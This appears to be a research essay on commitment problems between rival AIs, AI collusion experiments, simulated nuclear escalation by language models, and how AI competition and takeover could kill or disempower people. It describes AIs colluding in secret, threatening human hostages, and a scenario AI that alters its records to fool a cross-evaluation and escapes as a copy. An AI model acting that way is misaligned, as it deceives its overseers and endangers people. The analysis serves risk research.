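A *commitment problem* arises when a deal would benefit both sides but nothing can hold one of them to it later. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's expected value by 0.1. A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and nearly all the prize's value comes after that. Once A is stronger, war is worth 0.8 to it, so B can expect at most 0.2 from any bargain, compared with 0.3 from fighting now.

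B therefore attacks, although both would prefer a permanent 60/40 split. A can promise B its 40%, but B knows that A would gain by demanding new terms after the shift. B's prospects are even worse in Fearon's own version, where A makes every offer. A would then push B down to what B could get by fighting late, which in this example is nothing.

B can reason this way without expecting an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once its army was stronger.

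A could try to compensate B in advance by giving it everything produced before the shift. In the example, this would work if at least an eighth of the total value came before the shift, or at least 30% if A later left B with nothing. AIs that hope to use other galaxies can't compensate each other this way, because almost everything they want comes later.

A could also give up some of its new strength by handing over chips or sharing a discovery. European powers did something similar when they let rivals make matching territorial gains. Large transfers can create a new problem, however. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Chips are easier to transfer a few at a time, which would let both AIs keep the balance of power steady during the transfer.

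Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts because more data and computing power make AIs steadily more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up their own improvement. He is writing about war between AIs and humans, in which humans can expect to fall further behind. Rival AIs may improve at similar rates, in which case their relative power would hardly change.

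How likely the AIs are to reach a deal depends on how fast the takeoff is. If it is slow, they have time to renegotiate after each small shift in power. If one AI is about to leap ahead, its rivals have the least reason to believe that a deal would bind it, even though this is when they have the most reason to want one.

### Surprise attacks and secrets

A deal can also fail because attacking first gives too large an advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting. To give up a surprise attack, A needs a share of at least 0.65 (0.75 − 0.1) and B needs at least 0.45 (0.55 − 0.1). These shares add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both.

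Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the victim of a successful betrayal can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars between states. The problem could be worse between AIs if a successful intruder could delete a rival's model in minutes. Backups in secret locations would reduce the danger, but would also make any limit on the number of copies hard to check.

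Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each values war at $30, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each demands at least $80, and no split can satisfy both.

Rival AIs could try to compare what they know, but both have reason to exaggerate, so their statements would prove little. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army, but revealing its plans could have ruined them. An AI that had found a way into its rival's computers would have the same problem, because a demonstration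 would show the rival what to fix.

Goldstein adds that scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and that there is no record of earlier wars involving AIs. He also worries that humans and AIs would analyze the same evidence differently. Rival AIs with similar designs would differ less in their analysis, and could run simulated wars to compare their estimates.

Rival AIs might also find it easier to limit a war between themselves, once it started, than humans and AIs would. Goldstein argues that such limits depend on lines that both sides recognize and can cross in retaliation, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Two AIs could agree to spare each other's data centers, but that would not protect people who lived elsewhere.

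### Programs that read each other

Unlike states, which have to guess at each other's intentions, AIs might be able to read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) explains the theory of games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch to a different program.

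In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single ordinary round, both should defect. But if both players submit a program to play for them that cooperates when the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, they get 3 each. A player who switches to a different program while the other does not gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

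A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would refuse to cooperate over a harmless difference in spelling. Theorists have therefore studied more flexible programs, including ones that cooperate only if they can prove certain facts about how the other program will behave. In each case the promise is part of the program that acts, so breaking it would require a different program.

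Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models could understand such code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models are probably better, but these were short programs written by people.

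In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. The agents told not to deceive lost only a few points to the others.

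The researchers then used the scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on honest agents or on deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players collected colored coins and could gain one point by taking a coin that made the other player lose two. In that game, the plain score-maximizers displaced both other types.

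The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward, when the agents relied more on the results of earlier matches. Much of the cooperation was therefore ordinary reciprocity, which works when players expect to meet again. Rivals fighting until one is eliminated don't have that expectation.

The researchers also acted as referees in the experiment, running exactly the programs that the players had submitted and shown to each other. Without a referee, a rival AI could show one version of itself and run another, or change after the inspection. Its behavior would also come from a neural network with billions of learned numbers, which nobody can yet read the way they can read a short program. And an honest AI would take a risk by letting a rival inspect it, because the rival could look for weaknesses or steal its abilities.

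Hidden copies of an AI could undermine even a treaty that both sides understood perfectly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared computers below 5% of the world's AI computing power. Because the arms control treaty leaves only about 10% switched on, a cheater with 5% would have half as much computing power as all the declared computers still running.

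### Making betrayal expensive, or impossible

AIs that couldn't verify each other's intentions could still arrange to need each other, as the two misaligned AIs do in the same scenario. In Fearon's model, this dependence makes war more harmful to both sides. If war did each side harm worth 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1, B would expect only 0.1 from attacking before A's chance of winning rose to 0.9. B could get as much as 0.4 in a bargain after that rise, so it might reasonably wait. But A would have a strong incentive to learn to do B's part of the work, and B would lose its protection when A succeeded.

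The more permanent solution is for the AIs to jointly build an enforcer, such as the scenario's Consensus-1. They would face a version of the alignment problem that people failed to solve with them, because they would have to give a powerful new system the aims they agreed on. Each would also have to watch for hidden changes that favor the other. In the scenario, they end up only "fairly certain" that they have succeeded.

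The AIs might still agree to use an enforcer that could be faulty. In the first example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. If a faulty enforcer would leave both sides with nothing, A should accept a 60/40 deal when the chance of a fault is below about 17%, and B when it is below 25%. If war would be more destructive, both should accept a less reliable enforcer. AIs that can't build a reliable enough enforcer before the balance of power shifts would have to rely on a truce that either could break.

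### The mathematics of a merger

A merger would go further than an enforcer by giving the two AIs a single successor. If U_A and U_B are numerical measures of how well an outcome serves A and B, the successor could choose whatever maximizes

*w* · U_A + (1 − *w*) · U_B,

where *w* is the weight on A's aims. When the parties agree about the facts, a successor of this kind can achieve any efficient bargain, meaning one that nobody can improve for A without making it worse for B. That takes a suitable weight and, in some cases, a lottery or a rule for breaking ties.

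A weight of 0.6 doesn't necessarily give A 60% of the resources. If both AIs value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and could use it equally well, the successor does best by giving every galaxy to A. It would split them 60/40 if each AI's satisfaction grew with the logarithm of its share, so that extra resources mattered less as it got more. AIs without such diminishing returns would have to write the division into the deal separately.

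The weights also mean nothing until the parties agree on units for the scores. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten leaves B's preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the sum. If Hanson is right that AIs may lack explicit goals, there may be no scores to add. A rival might instead extract the part of an AI's neural network that ranks outcomes and build it into the successor. But the AIs would still need to know how strongly each of them held its preferences, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

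In 2017 Andrew Critch showed that when parties have different beliefs, an efficient deal between them shifts weight over time toward the party that predicts better. After each observation, the successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and an event occurs to which A had given a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability gives 0.12 and 0.32, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Three such events in a row would leave A with a weight of about 0.02.

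A has a good reason to sign this deal, which is in effect a bet that both A and B expect to win. A thinks the observation will probably not happen, in which case its weight would rise to about 0.86. On average, A expects a weight of 0.74, and B, using its own probabilities, expects 0.61.

Once the bet is settled, the loser would be better off under the old terms. A merger therefore removes the commitment problem only if neither original AI keeps enough power to undo it. Critch's result also means an AI that cared about people could start with a large weight in the merger and later lose most of it by predicting badly.

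### Experiments on cooperation and collusion

Today's language models often cooperate without any means of binding themselves to an agreement. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate both when sharing a network and when acting as firms choosing how much to produce, though the results depended on the model and the instructions.

Pricing experiments provide more detailed evidence. Sellers face a mild version of the rivals' dilemma, since all of them profit if prices stay high but each can gain by undercutting the rest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. They saw their own sales and profits but did not know how demand worked. The researchers made some agents patient and others shortsighted by telling them to maximize profit over longer or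 shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one shortsighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most of these results fit the theory. An AI that expects to lose its position soon has the same reason to break a deal as a shortsighted seller, and unequal information makes cheating harder to detect. Collusion collapsed with five sellers, which suggests that a few AIs would reach a settlement more easily than many would. The unequal pair did well because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. But the larger seller could not destroy the smaller one, whereas a much stronger AI might be able to destroy its rival.

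In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether models from different developers would collude. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations. The sellers played 20 runs of 200 rounds in each combination, without communicating. A score of 0 meant sellers earned competitive profits, and 1 meant they earned as much as a monopoly.

Markets in which every seller used the same model scored 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT sellers did badly because their prices usually drifted too high and drove customers away. Same-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than either model scored in its same-model market, but a market with one seller from each developer scored 0.02.

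Different developers' models can therefore cooperate, but Lee's data make the successful collusion look less strategic. Every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers kept that price, earned less than half the competitive profit, and described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. These habits help prevent price wars among sellers that share them, but a more calculating rival could exploit them.

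Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on pairs of models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied alliances against other players. They offered twelve models either a private channel to one partner or secret strategic advice for both, and described the offer as unfair to everyone else. Ten models accepted each offer at least 98% of the time.

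When offered the secret advice, GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. But when the private channel was described neutrally, without being called unfair, Claude accepted it every time.

Four small models then played a bluffing card game. Once partners could message each other, they challenged another player's claim at 31% of opportunities, down from 98%, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Nothing enforced these promises, but if one partner broke a promise, the other could lose only a card game.

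Together, these experiments make it plausible that AIs would form alliances readily. They are much weaker evidence that the alliances would last, because no player in the experiments could gain permanent control of everything by betraying its partner once.

### Whether similar AIs are really rivals

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so rival AIs might have a lot in common. Keppo and colleagues point out that this text includes textbook accounts of competition between a few sellers. When they paired a language model with a simpler learning algorithm that couldn't interpret its pricing signals, prices ended up only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. This result gives some support to Goldstein's suggestion that giving AIs very different designs would make it harder for them to act together, but Lee's results suggest that buying language models from different companies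 may not provide enough variety.

Copies of the same model can coordinate without planning to. *More than Independent* (2026) describes a game in which copies posted their answers on a common wiki, despite an explicit rule against sharing them. They found each other's pages because they tended to reuse the question's wording as the title. The more copies took part, the more often they broke the rule.

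Similarity could replace a binding promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an AI thinks its rival will make the same choice as it does with probability *s*. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* on average, and defecting is worth 5 − 4*s*, so cooperation is better if *s* is above about 71%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one AI's choice doesn't cause the other's. For two AIs to cooperate this way, both would have to accept the reasoning and expect each other to accept it.

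But AIs that think alike can still want different outcomes. If two AIs each want as much computing power as possible for themselves, they value the same thing but compete for it. None of these experiments measured whether models from different developers would be content to see each other's aims succeed.

Even a partial overlap in aims would help. Suppose each AI values resources held by its rival at some fraction of their value in its own hands. In the earlier example, where A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, B could do as well by waiting as by attacking if that fraction were at least a third. This assumes B would get the best terms A could later be willing to offer. If A could dictate the terms, the overlap would have to be much larger.

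## How people would die or lose power while AIs compete

As long as rival AIs can't hold one another to an agreement, each has reason to keep building, arming and looking for a chance to take over. This could kill people even if no AI wants them dead. Even people who survive could lose their say over the future.

### Heat from industry

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. At present this heat hardly matters. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates that it adds about 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the human-caused greenhouse effect. But machines that build more machines could multiply energy use thousands of times.

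*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives human energy use as 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (trillion watts). The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. Energy use would be 4,096 times today's level after 12 doublings and 8,192 times after 13, so industry on Earth would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun after 12 to 13 doublings.

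People would be in serious trouble before then. In Balbi and Lingam's model, the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If waste heat equals a fraction *x* of absorbed sunlight, the average surface temperature rises from 288 kelvin (15°C) to 288 × (1 + *x*)^(1/4) kelvin. Warming of 6°C therefore requires waste heat equal to about 8.6% of absorbed sunlight, nine doublings from today's level.

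| Extra warming | Likely effect | Doublings | If industry doubles monthly | Yearly | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Ecosystems may collapse worldwide | 9 | 9 months | 9 years | 90 years |
| 12°C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable | 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 100 years |
| 42°C | The planet begins to lose its water | 12 | 12 months | 12 years | 120 years |
| 54°C | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 12.6 | 13 months | 13 years | 126 years |

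These times assume that energy use grows in step with industry. Large errors in the figures would change them little, since machines that needed half as much energy would delay each threshold by only one doubling. If the top 100 meters of the oceans had to warm along with the air, temperatures would lag behind the table by four or five months with monthly doubling, and by about a year and a half with yearly doubling. If the AIs burned coal and gas, greenhouse gases would bring the warming sooner.

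World energy use has grown far more slowly than any of these rates, doubling about every 32 years since 1964. The case for yearly doubling comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and the output went into building more capacity. With the production methods of 2017 and no new science, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy can't grow that fast because nobody can manufacture the workers to staff the new factories.

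Yearly doubling would take time to begin, because the world has few robots and few of the machines that make them. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and output was doubling every six months, but the supply of precision gears would currently cap it at about 500,000 a year. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the next seven doublings took a year each, 6°C of warming would be about 13 years away. Monthly doubling would need technology far beyond what Binder assumes, such as the self-copying factories in Critch's faster story.

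If the AIs could build fusion reactors, they would not run out of fuel in time to protect people. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate of the deuterium in seawater, the oceans could power industry for about four million years, even if it used energy as fast as Earth absorbs it from sunlight.

### Land for solar power

Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal solar panels would heat the planet at most 30% as much as fusion plants of the same power, because most of the sunlight the panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

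But panels take up land. If they turn a tenth of the sunlight arriving above them into power, after all losses, industry would need an area as large as all the world's cropland after fewer than five doublings, and all the land on Earth after about eight. AIs could start with deserts and the sea, which would leave people their fields for longer. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, where AI's energy demand grows by 15% a year, panels cover the land by about 2100. An AI that relied on fusion would run into the heat limit instead.

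### Why rivals would keep expanding

Rival AIs would find it hard to slow down before the heat became deadly, because they share the warming but not the benefits of the factories that cause it. If ten AIs each run a tenth of the world's industry and one halves its energy use, that AI loses half its power, but total waste heat falls by only 5%, too little to make people much cooler.

Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. Redwood Research points out that this protects people only if all the AIs agree not to, or if the reluctant ones fight the rest. People would be safe from industrial growth under a single AI that dislikes change, but if there are ten AIs, one that wants to grow is enough to put pressure on the other nine. Binder estimates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which rivals could hardly ignore.

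The AIs would eventually have selfish reasons to limit the heat, since their own equipment needs cooling. They would probably act too late for people, because machines can work in heat that would kill a person. People might still survive in cooled shelters, but only if the AIs provided the energy or at least left the shelters' supply alone.

### Moving industry off the Earth

Factories and data centers in space would release their heat there and leave farmland free. They would also have more room to grow, since today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach the sun's total output, but fewer than 13 times to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If the AIs moved their industry to space early enough, people might keep a habitable planet even during a long industrial race.

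The move would help only if the energy stayed in space. Balbi and Lingam note that sending power down to Earth would add heat, just as burning fuel does. The AIs would also have to build the first rockets and space factories on Earth, where a competitor might gain more at first by building another ordinary power plant. And an AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could leave Earth with too little light. Soares lists this as one way an indifferent AI might kill everyone, but Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible.

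### War between AIs

A war could kill people much sooner than warming would. Data centers often share a power grid with water pumps, fertilizer plants and refrigerated warehouses. If an AI attacked the grid to shut down its rival's computers, nearby cities would lose their water and then much of their food. If the AIs had built their own power plants, attacks on those plants would harm people less, but the AIs would have little reason to repair the power lines that served everyone else.

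The weapons most dangerous to people may not be the most useful against an AI. A pathogen can't damage a data center, so releasing one would hurt a rival AI only if the rival still needed human workers or cared about people. Pandemics are therefore a more likely weapon early in the rivalry, when people still run mines and chip factories, or in a conflict with an aligned AI. Once machines do all the work, two AIs indifferent to people would do better to attack each other's hardware.

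The danger to humans also depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defense. The AI Futures Project argues that an AI willing to cause harm can look for any field that favors the attacker, such as biology, hacking or manipulation. The defender has to hold out in all of them. If there were four such fields, each with an independent 20% chance of favoring the attacker, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did.

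An AI that obeys the law and asks permission for important decisions is also slower than one that does neither. In the project's scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps criminal gangs so that governments will hire it to fight crime. The aligned AI, Elara-3, would either never consider this or have to ask first. But people who trust Elara-3 give it far more computing power. In the project's view, the two misaligned AIs would eventually have found a way to take over if Elara-3 had not been improving so fast.

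### People as hostages

The same scenario shows how an AI can gain from threatening people without attacking them. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it accepts only a quarter of space, partly to keep people from being killed.

We can use Fearon's bargaining model to estimate how much this concern lowers the share Elara-3 will accept. Suppose its side has a 90% chance of winning a war. If Elara-3 cared nothing for people and would lose a tenth of the total value by fighting, it should refuse any share below 80%. To accept 25%, it must regard the harm from war as equal to at least 65% of everything at stake, unless its dislike of risk explains part of the difference. Caring about people may therefore make an AI bargain badly on their behalf.

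Threatening to kill people gives an AI no leverage over a rival that is indifferent to them. If all the rivals are misaligned, they have little to gain from holding people hostage, except where a rival still depends on human labor. An aligned AI would defend people, but every other AI would then have a reason to acquire weapons that can kill people, because it could use them to threaten the aligned AI.

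Hostages are useful only while they are alive, so the threatening AI has some reason to keep most people alive until it gets its deal. But it also has reason to keep them vulnerable, for example by sabotaging vaccine factories or shelters, and it may have to prove that it is serious. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that relatively weak AIs could kill many people by making threats and then carrying them out to force humans to back down.

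### How language models behave in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how today's language models handle the kind of crisis that could lead to such a war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

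Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. They acted at the same time and could lie about their plans. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and its opponent couldn't tell.

According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's category, which both sides used in 95% of games, is broader because it also includes nuclear alerts and posturing. Claude escalated at least as far as using nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026),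 Payne describes the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available actions were concessions. After a nuclear move, opponents reduced their own level of force only 25% of the time.

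The results on time pressure are the most relevant to rival AIs. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost every match against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. In every game between a rising and a declining power, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it faces a similar deadline and has the same reason to strike early that Fearon described for states.

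In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test and found far less use of nuclear weapons. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis. Eight models chose from fixed lists of options, giving about 380,000 answers in total. The researchers asked every question five times and varied which real country the model was advising.

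In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though real differences in military doctrine might justify some of that gap.

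The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts whole games, which lasted almost 16 turns on average. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 27% over such a game. That is still well below Payne's figures, so the rest of the gap probably comes from facing an opponent that keeps escalating and from games that reward winning.

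Neither study shows what a misaligned AI would do in a real conflict. The models played or advised human leaders, nobody could die, and newer models have replaced most of them. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their lists left out options such as private negotiation. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time. Payne's sample is small, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the change.

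The studies do make it harder to assume that AIs will be cautious just because they reason well. Jensen and colleagues also cite 2024 research in which older models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. This unpredictability would be dangerous between rivals, since an AI that can't tell whether the other will attack has more reason to attack first.

### Takeover attempts that fail

More AIs mean more possible attempts to seize power. Suppose each misaligned AI has a 5% chance of making an attempt that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not it succeeds. The chance of at least one such attempt is then 40% with ten AIs and 64% with twenty. These figures assume that the AIs decide independently. If they reason similarly, there may be no attempts for a long time and then several at once.

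Redwood Research adds that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. It also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people than stronger ones. An AI with overwhelming power could disarm people without killing many of them, but one barely strong enough to win might have to kill most of its opponents to be confident of success. A weaker AI that gained only part of the world might also kill the people under its control because they could still help overthrow it.

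People can learn from premature attacks and improve their defenses only if those attacks are small. An AI with a 4% chance of taking over can still release a virus that kills people before anyone stops the takeover.

An AI may also have reason to limit the killing. Redwood Research suggests that sparing people could help it keep human allies for a while, and an AI would need allies more if it had strong rivals. People can also lower the death toll, even if they can't prevent a takeover. For example, better protection against pandemics would save lives no matter which AI caused one.

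### Losing power without mass death

People could avoid all these dangers and still lose control of their future. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Binder expects governments to have less reason to listen to their citizens once machines can generate the state's revenue and fight its wars. A small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a populous country without it, so governments that feared their neighbors would find it hard to refuse automation.

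Rival AIs could exploit that fear, as Agent-4 does when it offers governments help against the United States. It also breaks into the military software of countries that don't put it in charge of their weapons. The AI Futures Project thinks governments advised by a misaligned AI would make steadily worse decisions, because the advice would serve the AI's interests while appearing to serve the governments' own. This could happen without anyone dying, and the leaders may believe throughout that they are becoming stronger.

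In principle, people could discover such deception by asking one AI to check another. In the scenario, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records beforehand and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The tests still help the government conclude that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, but too late to keep control, because a copy has already escaped.

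Powerless people would not necessarily be poor. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled ten times, that would be about 1% of the total. But if all of that growth took place on Earth and energy use kept pace, the planet would be about 12°C hotter. For most people to live comfortably, the AIs would have to share what they produce and either build in space or stop expanding production.

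Rivalry between AIs might at least delay when humans' loss of power becomes permanent. An AI that needed human support against a competitor could give people back some influence in exchange.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of humanity on average. He attributed roughly 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, five to the takeover itself and four to AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die.

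Most of these guesses depend on whether AIs would care about people at all. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough. This implies about a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight caring would protect people from industrial expansion. He then allowed for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly. A reader who accepted the general argument put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10% to 15%, which would lower the 68% to at most 12%.

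Another reader doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would help them at all, arguing that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would give up about a billionth of its resources for people, which is a stronger condition than mildly preferring that they live. Nobody can yet test by experiment whether an AI would have that motivation.

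Christiano similarly thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, with a probability closer to 50% than to 99%. His estimate is the chance that deaths reach the billions, whereas Greenblatt's 50% is an average over all outcomes, so the two agree less closely than they appear to. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, but he later lowered it to about 20%.

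Neither estimate separates deaths before a settlement from deaths after it. Greenblatt counts extinction at any time within 300 years of a takeover, and assumes that AIs already hold effectively all power. His 20% chance that slight caring would not be enough combines several reasons, and competition between AIs is only one of them. Before a settlement, the AIs are competing by definition, so the figure for that period should be higher. How much higher depends on how much an AI would lose to its rivals by looking after people. If the figure were 60%, for example, the chance that slight caring would protect people from industrial expansion would fall from 68% to 34%.

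## Whether AIs that look after humans fall behind

Many AIs might prefer, at least slightly, that people stay alive. Before the AIs reach a settlement, this preference helps people only if an AI can act on it without falling too far behind rivals that don't share it.

### Why sparing humans looks cheap

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two civilizations spreading from neighboring stars into an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill the universe with happy people. The other, which he called the Locusts, only wants to spread as fast as possible. Shulman expected them to spread at almost the same speed, because the first can behave just like the Locusts until it reaches the farthest galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

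Until then, the first civilization's probes only need to carry an instruction to create happy people later. This might add a billionth to the huge amount of data each probe already holds for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman guessed that the addition would slow the probes by perhaps a trillionth. When the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the first civilization's probes would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

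The argument holds only if the race covers a limited distance. In an endless universe, even a tiny speed advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround the slower civilization. In our universe, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits the race to some billions of light-years. Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman's conclusion if the patient civilization starts with a large part of the frontier, but he pointed out that waiting so long would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

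However, people alive now can't wait billions of years for help. Shulman's first civilization could let everyone on its home planet die, win its share of the universe, and then create new people. His argument is good evidence that an AI could keep its values through a long race, but an instruction alone wouldn't keep existing humans alive through it.

Redwood Research's estimate of less than a billionth covers living people, and a rough calculation supports it. If AIs expand for 10 billion years, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time. The volume they reach grows with the cube of the time, so a month's delay would shrink it by about one part in 40 billion. Even a year's delay would shrink it by only about a third of a billionth.

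Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take far less, perhaps a trillionth of the resources. An AI could store the scans during the race and run them afterward, much as Shulman's probes carry their instruction. But it would need the scanning technology before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Redwood Research also counts the procedure as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

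### Whether an AI would pay even a small price

The reader who compared people to cheap apples pointed out that a billionth of everything could be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Another reader of Redwood Research's notes similarly pointed out that, at the limits of physics, the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years.

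Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that those who care about others don't always compare every possible use of a resource. He doubted that people would kill a planet of aliens for its matter, however much they could do with it, and thought AIs might have similar respect for those who already exist. He later gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that outside parties, such as alien civilizations, would give AIs enough incentive to spare people, if the AIs were open to such deals and nobody offered more for something else.

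After the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%. Both figures assume that AIs already hold all the power.

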